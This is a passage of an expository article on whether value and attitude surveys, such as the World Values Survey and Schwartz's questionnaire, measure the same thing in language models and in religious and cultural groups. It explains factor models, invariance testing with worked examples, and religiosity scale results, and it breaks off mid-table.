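# Measurement invariance in value and attitude surveys of language models across religious and cultural groups

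## How language models are surveyed about values

Large language models write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving them the questionnaires that social scientists use to study people's values and comparing their answers with those of human respondents. Researchers have used these comparisons to describe a model's values as Western, secular, or closer to those of Finland than to those of Jordan. These descriptions all assume what survey researchers call measurement invariance, which means roughly that the questions measure the same thing, on the same scale, in the model and in every group compared.

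One of the questions is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, put it to five versions of OpenAI's GPT and told each to reply with only a number. For a similar ten-point religiosity question, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, report an average of 6.7 for the United States and 6.4 for Slovakia. A model that answers 4 would score below both averages but may not be less religious than the average American or Slovak. The American average describes rather few Americans, since 39% of them answered 10. An American and a Slovak who both answer 7 may not mean the same thing by it, and it is unclear what "in your life" refers to when the respondent is a model.

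### Items, traits and scores

An item is a question or statement in a questionnaire, together with its answer scale. Nobody can observe religiosity directly, so researchers infer it from the answers to several items, such as how important God is to a person, how often the person prays, and whether children should learn religious faith at home. A latent trait is an attitude or value that researchers infer this way. They use several items because things unrelated to the trait, such as odd wording or a habit of choosing high numbers, also affect the answers to each one, and some of these effects cancel out in the total.

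Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the trait it is said to measure. If a model answers 4 to the God question on every run, the answer is perfectly reliable but may have nothing to do with religiosity, since the model might give a number near the middle of any ten-point scale. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) adopts the textbook rule that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Researchers have been slow to check even reliability. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for eliciting values or cultural orientation from language models and found reliability statistics in only three.

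### Where the questions and the human data come from

Most of this research draws on the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981, in seven rounds called waves. Its interviewers mostly visit respondents at home. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, with 94,278 respondents from 65 nations after data cleaning. The European Values Study asks the same questions about cultural values in Europe, and researchers often merge the two surveys into the Integrated Values Surveys. Tao and colleagues used a version of the merged data with 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories.

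The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, among them security, tradition and self-direction, or nineteen in a refined version. His Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values indirectly. Each item describes a person to whom something matters, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *AI Psychometrics* gave the current 57-item version to language models. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* had four models complete it ten times each and compared the results with published data from 53,472 people in 49 nations. The European Social Survey, which has run about every two years since 2002, includes a 21-item version, and the World Values Survey has included a ten-item battery inspired by Schwartz's questionnaire.

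A third source is the Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose 24 content questions measure six dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Its formulas use the average answers from a sample. Hofstede meant the module to compare similar respondents from two or more countries, not to score one person, so it is poorly suited to a single language model.

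Scores from these traditions do not convert into one another. Didenko and colleagues point out that a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no direct counterpart on a scale from sacred to secular. *Elements of Schwartz’s Model in the WVS* tries to place Schwartz's items in a common scheme with the dimensions of the other traditions, but this work is exploratory and uses human data.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

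The best-known summary of the World Values Survey is a chart developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis concerns how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the second concerns how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Ten survey items determine a country's position on the chart. The table lists these items as Tao and colleagues put them to models. It divides them between the axes in the same way as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026).

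| Axis | Item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival / self-expression | Happiness | 1 to 4 |
| | Whether most people can be trusted | yes, or one must be careful |
| | Signing a petition | have done, might do, would never do |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | Aims for the country (post-materialist index) | two picks from four |
| Traditional / secular-rational | Importance of God | 1 to 10 |
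| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | National pride | 1 to 4 |
| | Greater respect for authority | good, don't mind, bad |
| | Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | up to five picks from eleven |

To rebuild the map, Tao and colleagues first standardised every answer, so that a ten-point item would not outweigh one with two options. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of items along which respondents differ most, and rotated the result so that each item counts mainly toward one sum. They kept two sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled them to the units of the published map:

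x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, taken first within each survey year and then across years. The two sums account for 39% of the variation among individuals. In analyses of country averages, two dimensions account for more than 70%, so the map describes differences between countries much better than differences between individuals.

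The researchers place a model on the map by standardising its ten answers with the human means and standard deviations, applying the human weights, and plotting the point. Any ten valid answers will produce a position, so the procedure does not test whether a model's answers are related to one another in the way people's answers are.

Tao and colleagues had to leave Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan off the cultural map, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers in each country. All five have Muslim majorities, which matters for comparing models with religious groups. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, observe that missing answers are concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept such countries and scored them on the remaining items.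 They also gave every item on an axis equal weight, so their distances are in different units from those of Tao and colleagues.

### Getting an answer out of a model

The simplest method is forced choice, in which the prompt lists the options and tells the model to pick one without explanation. Tao and colleagues did this with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to zero, so that the model almost always gave its most probable answer. They varied the description of the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person", "a world citizen") instead of repeating the same question, and averaged the answers over ten versions.

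A forced-choice question gets a single answer from a model, whereas a national survey gets a distribution of answers. Where the software permits it, researchers can get a distribution from the model by reading the probability it assigns to each option as the next piece of text. Companies that host commercial models rarely expose these probabilities, so researchers usually ask the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count the answers. Atari and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question, roughly the size of a national sample. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, drew 300 for each of 260 World Values Survey questions, from four models and in up to three written languages.

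Daryani and colleagues object that variation across a model's responses does not necessarily represent variation in a population, so they ask the model what share of people would choose each option. They average ten such replies and take the expected value. If a model puts 20% of a population at 1 and 80% at 10, the item value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2, which they can compare with a survey mean. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that such stated distributions came closer to human ones than either sampling or option probabilities did, and that models able to describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when answering one at a time. This method elicits the model's estimate of other people's opinions, so it would be a mistake to report the result as the model's own position.

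Free-text methods do not use an answer scale. The model writes as it would for an ordinary user, and a person or another program then codes which values the text expresses. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) did this with 300,000 real conversations and reduced the results to four axes, one of which contrasts emotional warmth with rigour. This approach is closer to what users encounter, but the coding becomes part of the instrument and adds its own errors. The results may also differ from those of a questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of open-weight models in which the median rank correlation between questionnaire answers and free-text completions was only 0.04.

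Any of these methods can be combined with persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given country, religion or other description. Czolgowski and Iyasele built 63 personas from country, sex, age group and education. Tao and colleagues asked for "an average human being" born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. Their default prompt names no country but still asks for an average human being, so it also sets a persona, though a vague one. The answers to it may show what the model produces for a typical person rather than what it would produce without a persona.

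### Three comparisons

Papers in this field switch freely between comparing models with each other, comparing a model with people, and comparing simulated groups. These comparisons require different assumptions, even when they use the same data.

Models can be compared with each other without human respondents. In 2026, The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models. Tunguz's *AI Worldviews* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out very similar, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were far apart. Interpreting that gap as a difference in values assumes that the survey items work the same way in every model. If one model avoids the ends of a scale and another does not, their scores will differ even if the models do not differ in anything that deserves to be called a value.

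Setting a model beside a human group asks for a good deal more. The items must reflect the same latent trait in the model as in people, and a 4 from the model must stand for the same amount of it as a 4 from a person. It also matters what part of the group's answers the model is supposed to match. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe as standard a score, introduced by Santurkar and colleagues, that compares whole distributions:

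alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points that answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. If half the people in a country answer 1 to the God question and half answer 10, and a model always answers 5, their means are half a point apart. But the Wasserstein distance is 4.5 out of a possible 9, so the alignment on that question is only 0.5. The model therefore looks like a close match when a study compares means but not when it compares distributions.

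To simulate groups, researchers ask a model to answer as an Egyptian and then as a Briton, and compare the answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested four models this way on 101 questions and thirteen country conditions. The comparison assumes that changing the persona changes the model's answers as belonging to the real group would change a person's. It does not require the model to have values of its own. An error that is the same for every persona drops out of the difference. But researchers check the result against the real gap between Egyptians and Britons, which is meaningful only if the survey items measure the same thing in the same way in both countries.

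Success in one comparison does not guarantee success in another. In data from Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers without a country in the prompt lay 0.20 map units from Finland, closer than to any other country. When told to answer as a person born and living in Finland, the model landed 2.43 units away. It imitated Jordanians better, with the equivalent prompt reducing its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 units.

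### The finding that made the method popular

In a paper circulated in September 2023, Atari and colleagues compared GPT with 65 nations on the 262 variables that remained after data cleaning. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. They also correlated GPT's answers with the average answers of each nation's population. This correlation was weaker for nations that were culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with data on that distance). They described this pattern with the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

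Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 units from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models' positions were similar mainly on one axis, where all five were toward the self-expression end. Their positions were scattered on the traditional–secular axis, which includes the question about God, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. Tao and colleagues suggest English prompts, skewed training text and the values of an American development team as possible causes, but the effects of these cannot be separated with the study's design.

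Finding that a model is closest to the West also doesn't show that it is close, because some group has to be closest. In a principal component analysis of their much larger set of questions, Atari and colleagues found GPT to be an outlier among human populations on the third and fourth components, which a two-dimensional chart leaves out. The newer models in The Economist's analysis differ from Western populations even in two dimensions. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most of them fall in the same quarter of the map as the Western democracies but are generally more secular and more self-expressive than those countries. Later studies, including Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) and Nguyen and Ahmad, have replicated the Western pattern, though Nguyen and Ahmad dispute that a single model's coordinates can yet be read with much precision.

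## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

Take two equally religious people from different countries and ask both how important God is in their lives. If the question is measurement invariant, a given answer is as likely from one of them as from the other. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the exact condition and credits it to the psychometrician Mellenbergh:

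F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the answer, w is the respondent's latent trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. If invariance holds, then once we know how religious a person is, knowing their country doesn't help predict their answer. Groups may still differ in their average answers, but only because they differ in the trait. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance with equal scores, since comparable scores need not be equal.

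The condition covers the whole distribution of answers, which is more than most survey researchers require. Meredith also defines a weaker version, which requires only that the average and spread of answers at each level of the trait be the same in every group. The spread matters when someone uses scores to select individuals, because if answers are noisier in one group, two equally qualified applicants can have different chances of admission. Researchers who compare group averages usually require only that people at the same level of the trait have the same expected answer, whatever their group.

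A questionnaire is invariant only for a particular division into groups. Meredith notes that a measure could be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a question that works alike in Nigeria and Indonesia could still work differently for Christians and Muslims within Nigeria. The definition also assumes that everyone compared has the trait. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, point out that giving a language model a human personality test therefore assumes that it has personality in the human sense.

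### The factor model

Since nobody observes the trait, researchers cannot check the definition directly. They assume a simple relation between trait and answer, and then test whether that relation is the same in every group. The usual choice is the factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The loading is the change in the expected answer when the trait rises by one unit. The error is whatever else affected that answer, such as a misreading or a passing mood, and it averages zero. Each item has its own intercept, loading and error variance (the spread of its errors), and all of these may differ between groups. Across a whole group the errors cancel:

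mean answer = intercept + loading × mean trait

A high mean answer can come from a high mean trait or a high intercept, and a single item can't distinguish the two. Using several items helps because a more religious group should score higher on all of them, by amounts proportional to the loadings, whereas an unusual intercept affects only its own item.

Researchers estimate the loadings from the way answers go together. If the errors on two items are unrelated, then

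covariance of two items = loading of one × loading of the other × variance of the trait

so items that reflect the trait strongly rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. This requires many respondents who differ from one another.

The trait has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Remizova, Davidov and Rudnev (2023), in *Religious involvement across Europe*, tested a three-item religiosity scale from the European Social Survey and set the loading of one item, self-assessed religiosity, to 1. The trait then has the units of that item. Another common choice is to give the trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The choice is harmless within one group, but comparing groups requires a common scale, which is hard to establish without assuming in advance that some items are invariant.

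### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B are equally religious, with a mean trait of 0.8, on a scale that other, invariant items tie together across the two groups. On "importance of God" both groups have a loading of 1.5, but the intercept is 6 in A and 4 in B. Perhaps people in A speak of God in strong terms out of convention, whatever they believe. The mean answers are:

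A: 6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 7.2

B: 4 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 5.2

Anyone who treats these averages as measures of religiosity will wrongly conclude that A is more religious by two points on a ten-point scale.

Now suppose a language model answers 7. That is 0.2 points from A's mean and 1.8 from B's, so the model looks close to A and far from B. But A and B have the same average religiosity, so the model's religiosity cannot be closer to one average than to the other. To get from an answer back to the trait, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, rearrange the factor model and leave out the error:

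trait = (answer − intercept) / loading

An answer of 7 implies a trait of (7 − 6) / 1.5 = 0.67 under A's parameters, slightly below the average person in either group, and (7 − 4) / 1.5 = 2.0 under B's, well above the average. We cannot tell from the answer which parameters apply to the language model, if either set does.

The last column of the table lowers B's loading to 0.5 and leaves everything else as it was.

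| | Group A | Group B | Group B with loading 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Loading | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean trait | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean answer | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Trait implied by an answer of 7 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Change in the answer when the trait rises by 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the loadings are equal, differences within each group can be compared across groups, even though the group averages cannot. Suppose that in both groups daily worshippers are 2 units more religious than people who never worship. With a loading of 1.5 in both A and B, their answers differ by 3 points in each group, and a researcher will correctly find that worship is associated with the same difference in religiosity. If B's loading is 0.5 instead, the gap in B shrinks to 1 point, and worship seems to matter a third as much there, although the difference in religiosity is still 2 units.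 The same problem arises in persona prompting. If a language model's answer changes by 3 points between a secular and a devout persona, the change equals 2 units of religiosity using A's loading and 6 using B's.

### Four levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same trait in every group. It would fail if attending services reflected religiosity in one country but only village social life in another. Loadings and intercepts may still differ freely between groups, so Leitgöb and colleagues allow no comparison between groups when only configural invariance holds. Remizova and colleagues would compare the direction of an association, such as whether religiosity rises or falls with age.

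With metric invariance the loadings are equal too, so a unit of the trait is the same size in every group. Researchers can then compare the trait's covariances with other variables, and regression slopes in the original units. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* treats metric invariance as necessary and sufficient for comparing correlations between traits. Researchers still cannot compare averages, because the zero point may differ between groups, as it does in the worked example.

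Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts across groups. People with the same trait level then have the same expected answer whichever group they belong to, so researchers can compare latent means. If every item meets this condition, they can also compare average raw answers, because two groups' averages on an item then differ by the loading times the difference in their mean trait levels.

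Residual invariance, which many authors call strict invariance, adds the requirement that error variances be equal across groups. Researchers disagree about its importance. Leitgöb and colleagues state that it has no direct consequences for comparing latent means or associations, and that most applied studies do not test it. It does matter for raw scores, because a group with noisier answers has scores that vary more and correlate more weakly, even if the underlying traits vary and correlate as they do in the other group.

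Wu and colleagues consider residual invariance necessary for latent comparisons too. Following Deshon and also Lubke and Dolan, they argue that unequal error variances are harmless only if the errors on different items are unrelated once the trait is taken into account. A second influence, such as a wish to please the interviewer, could affect several items and make their errors related. Unequal error variances therefore seem worth investigating. But equal error variances would not rule out such an influence, because it could be equally strong in both groups.

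| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items reflect which trait | the structure of the answers |
| Metric | also the loadings | covariances, regression slopes and correlations of the trait |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | latent means, and average raw scores if all items qualify |
| Residual | also the error variances | raw scores in full, including their spread and correlations |

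Researchers have not always tested the level of invariance their comparisons require. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review of applied psychology in which 99% of invariance studies tested loadings but only 12% tested intercepts.

### Running the test

The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971. It is confirmatory because researchers specify in advance which items reflect which trait. Software then estimates the loadings, intercepts and variances that best reproduce the observed means, variances and covariances.

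Researchers usually begin by fitting the measurement model to each group separately. If it fits, they fit it to all groups at once with every loading and intercept free to differ, which gives the configural baseline. They then constrain the loadings to be equal across groups and fit the model again. Next they constrain the intercepts too, while letting the groups' trait means differ. Those who want residual invariance then constrain the error variances. Each set of constraints worsens the fit or leaves it unchanged, so researchers judge at each step whether the fit has worsened too much. If a step fails, they do not go on to the next one.

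The oldest measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²), which multiplies the discrepancy between the measurement model and the data by roughly the number of respondents. In a large enough sample, a trivial difference between groups is therefore statistically significant. Two other indices correct for this in different ways:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters estimated from them. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is best. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which the items are unrelated, marked with a subscript 0, and 1 is best. Common standards for the baseline are a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95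 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 or 0.08. At each later step, CFI should not fall by more than 0.01 and RMSEA should not rise by more than 0.015.

Van de Vijver, Avvisati and colleagues (2019), in *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies*, use an example with three items on whether France should admit different kinds of immigrants. The seven groups they compare are the European Social Survey rounds from 2002 to 2014, with about 13,000 French respondents in total.

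| Measurement model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | – |
| Metric | 79.46 | 12 | 0.997 | 0.021 |
| Scalar | 232.59 | 24 | 0.990 | 0.026 |

One of the three loadings sets the factor's unit of measurement, so equal loadings mean that two loadings in each of six rounds must match those of the seventh, which accounts for the 12 degrees of freedom. Equal intercepts add another 12. CFI falls by 0.003 with equal loadings and by a further 0.007 with equal intercepts, so the scale passes at every level by this criterion. The chi-square differences, however, are highly significant, which counts against invariance. Van de Vijver and colleagues accept invariance but concede that the evidence is not completely conclusive.

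The first row contains zeros because a configural model with three items has as many parameters as there are quantities to explain, so it fits any data perfectly and tests nothing. Remizova and colleagues had the same problem with their three religiosity items. A single trait needs at least four items before this baseline model can fail. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers often test the baseline inadequately in any case. If the baseline is wrong, the later steps compare the parameters of a model that describes no group properly.

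Two recent studies show the usual outcomes. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) tested a scale of media and information literacy in the United States and Singapore. CFI fell by 0.003 when loadings were constrained to be equal and by 0.008 when intercepts were also constrained, so the scale reached scalar invariance. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. CFI fell by at most 0.007 on any scale with equal loadings, but by 0.023 to 0.061 with equal intercepts. The study therefore compares relations between the traits and advises caution about differences in their means.

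### Cut-offs, and why many groups strain them

The cut-offs are conventions. They come largely from simulations, in which statisticians generate artificial data with known parameters and record how much each index changes. Wu and colleagues' own data show how much depends on the rule. They compared eighth-grade mathematics scores from seven countries in all 21 possible pairs:

| Rule | Pairs that pass on equal loadings | Pairs that pass on equal intercepts |
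|---|---|---|
| Chi-square difference not significant | 2 | 0 |
| CFI of at least 0.90 | 21 | 19 |
| CFI falls by no more than 0.01 | 19 | 7 |

They rely on the change in CFI because they consider the chi-square rule too strict and the fixed CFI level too lenient. By that rule, seven pairs of countries reached scalar invariance (equal intercepts). All seven were culturally similar pairs, such as Canada and the United States, and none paired an East Asian country with an English-speaking one.

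The published cut-offs are not quite settled. Remizova and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Chen for a maximum RMSEA change of 0.015, while Van de Vijver and colleagues cite the same paper for 0.03. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses both, allowing changes of up to 0.03 in RMSEA and 0.02 in CFI for equal loadings, and up to 0.015 in RMSEA and 0.01 in CFI for equal intercepts.

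Invariance is harder to test across dozens of countries. With ten items and 50 countries, each step adds 9 × 49 = 441 equalities, all hypothesized to hold exactly. That is almost never true of real data, and the combined national samples include tens of thousands of respondents, enough to detect very small departures. In simulations with many groups, Sokolov (2019) found a critical drop in CFI of about 0.02 for equal loadings and thresholds (the counterpart of intercepts for items with a few ordered answers). The usual limit of 0.01 would therefore reject some invariant scales by chance.

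A single index for all countries also does little to show why invariance failed. Van de Vijver and colleagues observe that it is usually hard to tell whether parameters really differ or the index is sensitive to negligible differences. In their experience, large surveys often pass at the metric level but fail at the scalar level, which is required for comparing means. Researchers disagree about whether the surveys or the standard is at fault.

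### Partial and approximate invariance

The oldest remedy is partial invariance, in which researchers let the parameters of the items that fail the test differ between groups and keep the rest equal. If "importance of God" in the worked example is one of four religiosity items and the other three are invariant, freeing its intercept lets the software estimate intercepts of 6 for A and 4 for B, and both groups get their correct mean of 0.8. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed the method in 1989. They, and later Steenkamp and Baumgartner, suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough.

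Leitgöb and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether partial invariance is enough for comparing means. A few studies found that it is not, while more recent simulations by Pokropek and colleagues found that it is under various conditions. Partial invariance is impractical in large surveys, where researchers often have to free most of the items, meaning they let those items' parameters differ between groups. They usually choose which items to free by how much each change would improve the model's fit, and with many candidates, some will seem worth freeing by chance.

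Bayesian approximate invariance lets every parameter differ slightly between groups. Researchers give the difference between two groups' loadings a prior distribution centred on zero, which states which values are plausible before the data are seen. A prior variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The estimate is a compromise between the prior and the data. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When a few are large, the prior pulls the deviating parameters toward the average and pushes the invariant ones away from their true values. Researchers have not agreed on a size for the prior variance, and the choice can change the ranking of countries even among measurement models that fit well.

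The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, also starts from the configural model, with the trait given a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. It then exploits the fact that the trait's scale is arbitrary. Giving a group any other mean and variance leaves the fit unchanged, as long as its loadings and intercepts change to match:

new loading = old loading / √variance

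new intercept = old intercept − mean × old loading / √variance

The software searches for the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. For each parameter, it adds a penalty for every pair of groups, roughly equal to the square root of the difference between the two groups' values. One difference of 0.9 adds about 0.95 to the total, while nine differences of 0.1 add about 2.8. The solution therefore tends to have a few parameters that differ a lot and many that hardly differ. Researchers also don't have to examine pairs of countries themselves, which in a 50-country survey would mean 1,225 pairs for each item.

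An aligned model fits exactly as well as the configural model, so its fit can't be used to judge whether the resulting group means are trustworthy. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, suggest as a rule of thumb that the means are probably trustworthy if no more than 25% of the parameters differ significantly between groups. In their data on the civic knowledge of 14-year-olds, from 14 countries surveyed twice, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings differed, for an average of 22%. If more than 25% differ, they recommend simulating data from the estimates and checking that the method recovers the group means with a correlation of at least 0.98.

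The 25% rule rests on a limited number of simulations, and Van de Vijver and colleagues add that it ignores how large the differences are and where they occur. If the differences are concentrated in three of 30 countries, the percentage will be low, but those three may still not be comparable with the others.

Alignment and the Bayesian method assume that most groups agree on each parameter. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when countries form blocs by region, religion or cultural zone, and that the methods then treat the largest bloc as the invariant one. In a survey of mostly Christian countries, they could therefore treat the Muslim pattern of answers as a deviation from the Christian one. An alternative, mixture multigroup factor analysis, looks for sets of groups that share parameters.

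### Differential item functioning and anchor items

The factor model treats answers as points on a continuous scale, which suits a ten-point item better than a yes-or-no question such as whether most people can be trusted. For items with few answers, researchers often use item response theory, which models the probability of each answer. For a yes-or-no item the usual formula is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (trait − b)))

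The discrimination a is how steeply the probability of a yes rises with the trait, and it corresponds to the loading. The difficulty b is the level of the trait at which yes and no are equally likely. It corresponds to the intercept, though a higher difficulty means fewer yes answers. If a or b differs between groups, people at the same level of the trait answer differently depending on their group, and the item shows differential item functioning. When only b differs, the differential functioning is uniform, meaning that the same group is more likely to say yes at every level of the trait. When a differs, it is non-uniform, and one group may be more likely to say yes at low levels and less likely at high levels. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to examine whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

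Researchers can also look for uniform differential item functioning by adding the group to the factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + β × group + error

In the worked example, with both loadings at 1.5 and group coded as 0 for A and 1 for B, β for "importance of God" is −2. This is the part of the gap between the groups that religiosity does not explain. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this method requires smaller samples than the multi-group test. Its standard form assumes equal loadings, so it cannot detect non-uniform differences.

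All of these methods have to compare people with the same level of a trait, but researchers estimate that level from the same items they suspect of bias. Suppose group A scores 2 points higher than group B on "importance of God", the groups score the same on a second item, and both items have a loading of 1.5. The groups may be equally religious, with B's scores on the God item 2 points too low. Or B may be less religious by 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units, with its scores on the second item 2 points too high. Both explanations fit the data equally well. To choose between them, researchers must decide that some item, called an anchor item, works the same way in both groups and use it to put the groups on a common scale.

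Researchers do not entirely agree on what an anchor must satisfy. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which uses four anchors, requires equal loadings and states that thresholds or intercepts may vary without biasing comparisons of latent means. Leitgöb and colleagues require at least two items with equal loadings and equal intercepts. The equation for the mean answer supports the stricter requirement, because if the intercepts of all the anchors may differ freely between groups, any gap in their mean answers could come from the intercepts or from the trait, and the data cannot separate the two.

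### What the test cannot detect

A bias that all the items share passes unnoticed. Suppose that people in B understate their religiosity on every question, so that each intercept is lower than in A by c times the item's loading. Then in B:

mean answer = (intercept − c × loading) + loading × mean trait = intercept + loading × (mean trait − c)

An honest group with a mean trait lower by c would produce the same right-hand side. If c is 1.33, "importance of God" reads 2 points too low in B, as in the worked example, but now every other item is also shifted in proportion to its loading. The software will therefore report scalar invariance and a mean religiosity of −0.53 for B instead of 0.8. A larger sample will make this estimate more precise but will not correct it.

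Muthén and Asparouhov explain that if most items are biased by the same amount, alignment will treat them as invariant and identify the unbiased items as deviant. Meredith argues that bias in an item or test probably comes from latent variables unrelated to what the test was meant to measure. A tendency to agree with every item would be one such variable. If it is stronger in one group and all the items are worded in the same direction, it will look like a group difference in the trait.

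Passing an invariance test is also weak evidence when the sample is small. Wu and colleagues note that a non-significant difference does not prove that the parameters are equal, and with 100 respondents per group even a substantial difference can go undetected.

Passing an invariance test also does not establish what trait the questions measure. Wu and colleagues distinguish a latent variable, which an analyst constructs from the answers, from a construct such as religiosity, which gets its meaning from a theory. Questions about God, prayer, worship and the religious education of children might pass at the scalar level in every country and still measure how devout people wish to appear. To find out, researchers need evidence beyond the answers, such as whether people with high scores give more of their time or money to their congregation, or whether close friends describe them as religious.

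## Do the surveys work alike across human religions and cultures?

Most of the surveys do not work similarly enough across religions and cultures for researchers to compare group averages. In tests on large international samples, some of the main religion and value scales reach scalar invariance (equal loadings and intercepts), but only within a limited set of countries. Researchers have placed many language models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but its two axes fall short of even the lower levels of invariance outside a few rich democracies.

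### Religiosity

Remizova, Rudnev and Davidov (2024), in *In Search of a Comparable Measure of Generalized Individual Religiosity*, looked for a measure of how religious people are, whatever their religion. They used the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 60 countries between 2010 and 2014. Its religion items include belief in God, the importance of God and of religion, prayer, attendance at services, belonging to a denomination, membership in religious organisations, confidence in religious institutions, and how religious people consider themselves to be. The researchers first tested a measurement model derived from theory, using multi-group factor analysis and alignment, and found that it was not invariant across all the countries. They then proposed four simpler models, each with a single trait, and four overlapping groups of countries in which these models were approximately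 invariant.

The items on prayer, the importance of religion and confidence in religious institutions were more comparable than the others. "Importance of God" was not among them. *Measurement of the Generalized Religiosity in the World Values Survey* (Remizova, 2020), an earlier master's thesis on the same data, recommended using that item only to compare Western countries. It is one of the ten items on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so a model's distance from Jordan or Pakistan depends partly on a question that may not be comparable there.

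Remizova and colleagues rejected both metric and scalar invariance for the European Social Survey's Religious Involvement scale, even though a short scale in a more uniform region might be expected to do better. The scale has three items: how religious people say they are, from 0 to 10; how often they attend services, apart from weddings and funerals; and how often they pray outside services. In their European study, they tested it in all nine rounds from 2002 to 2018, with 22 to 32 countries per round and 437,990 respondents in total. The configural level could not fail because the scale has only three items. With equal loadings, RMSEA was above 0.08 in every round. When they made the intercepts equal too, CFI fell by 0.104 to 0.153, at least ten times the usual limit of 0.01.

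After alignment, between 42% and 51% of the loadings and intercepts still differed, depending on the round, well above the rule-of-thumb limit of 25%. The table gives the average share of countries in which each item deviated.

| Item | Loading deviates | Intercept deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at services | 46% | 62% |
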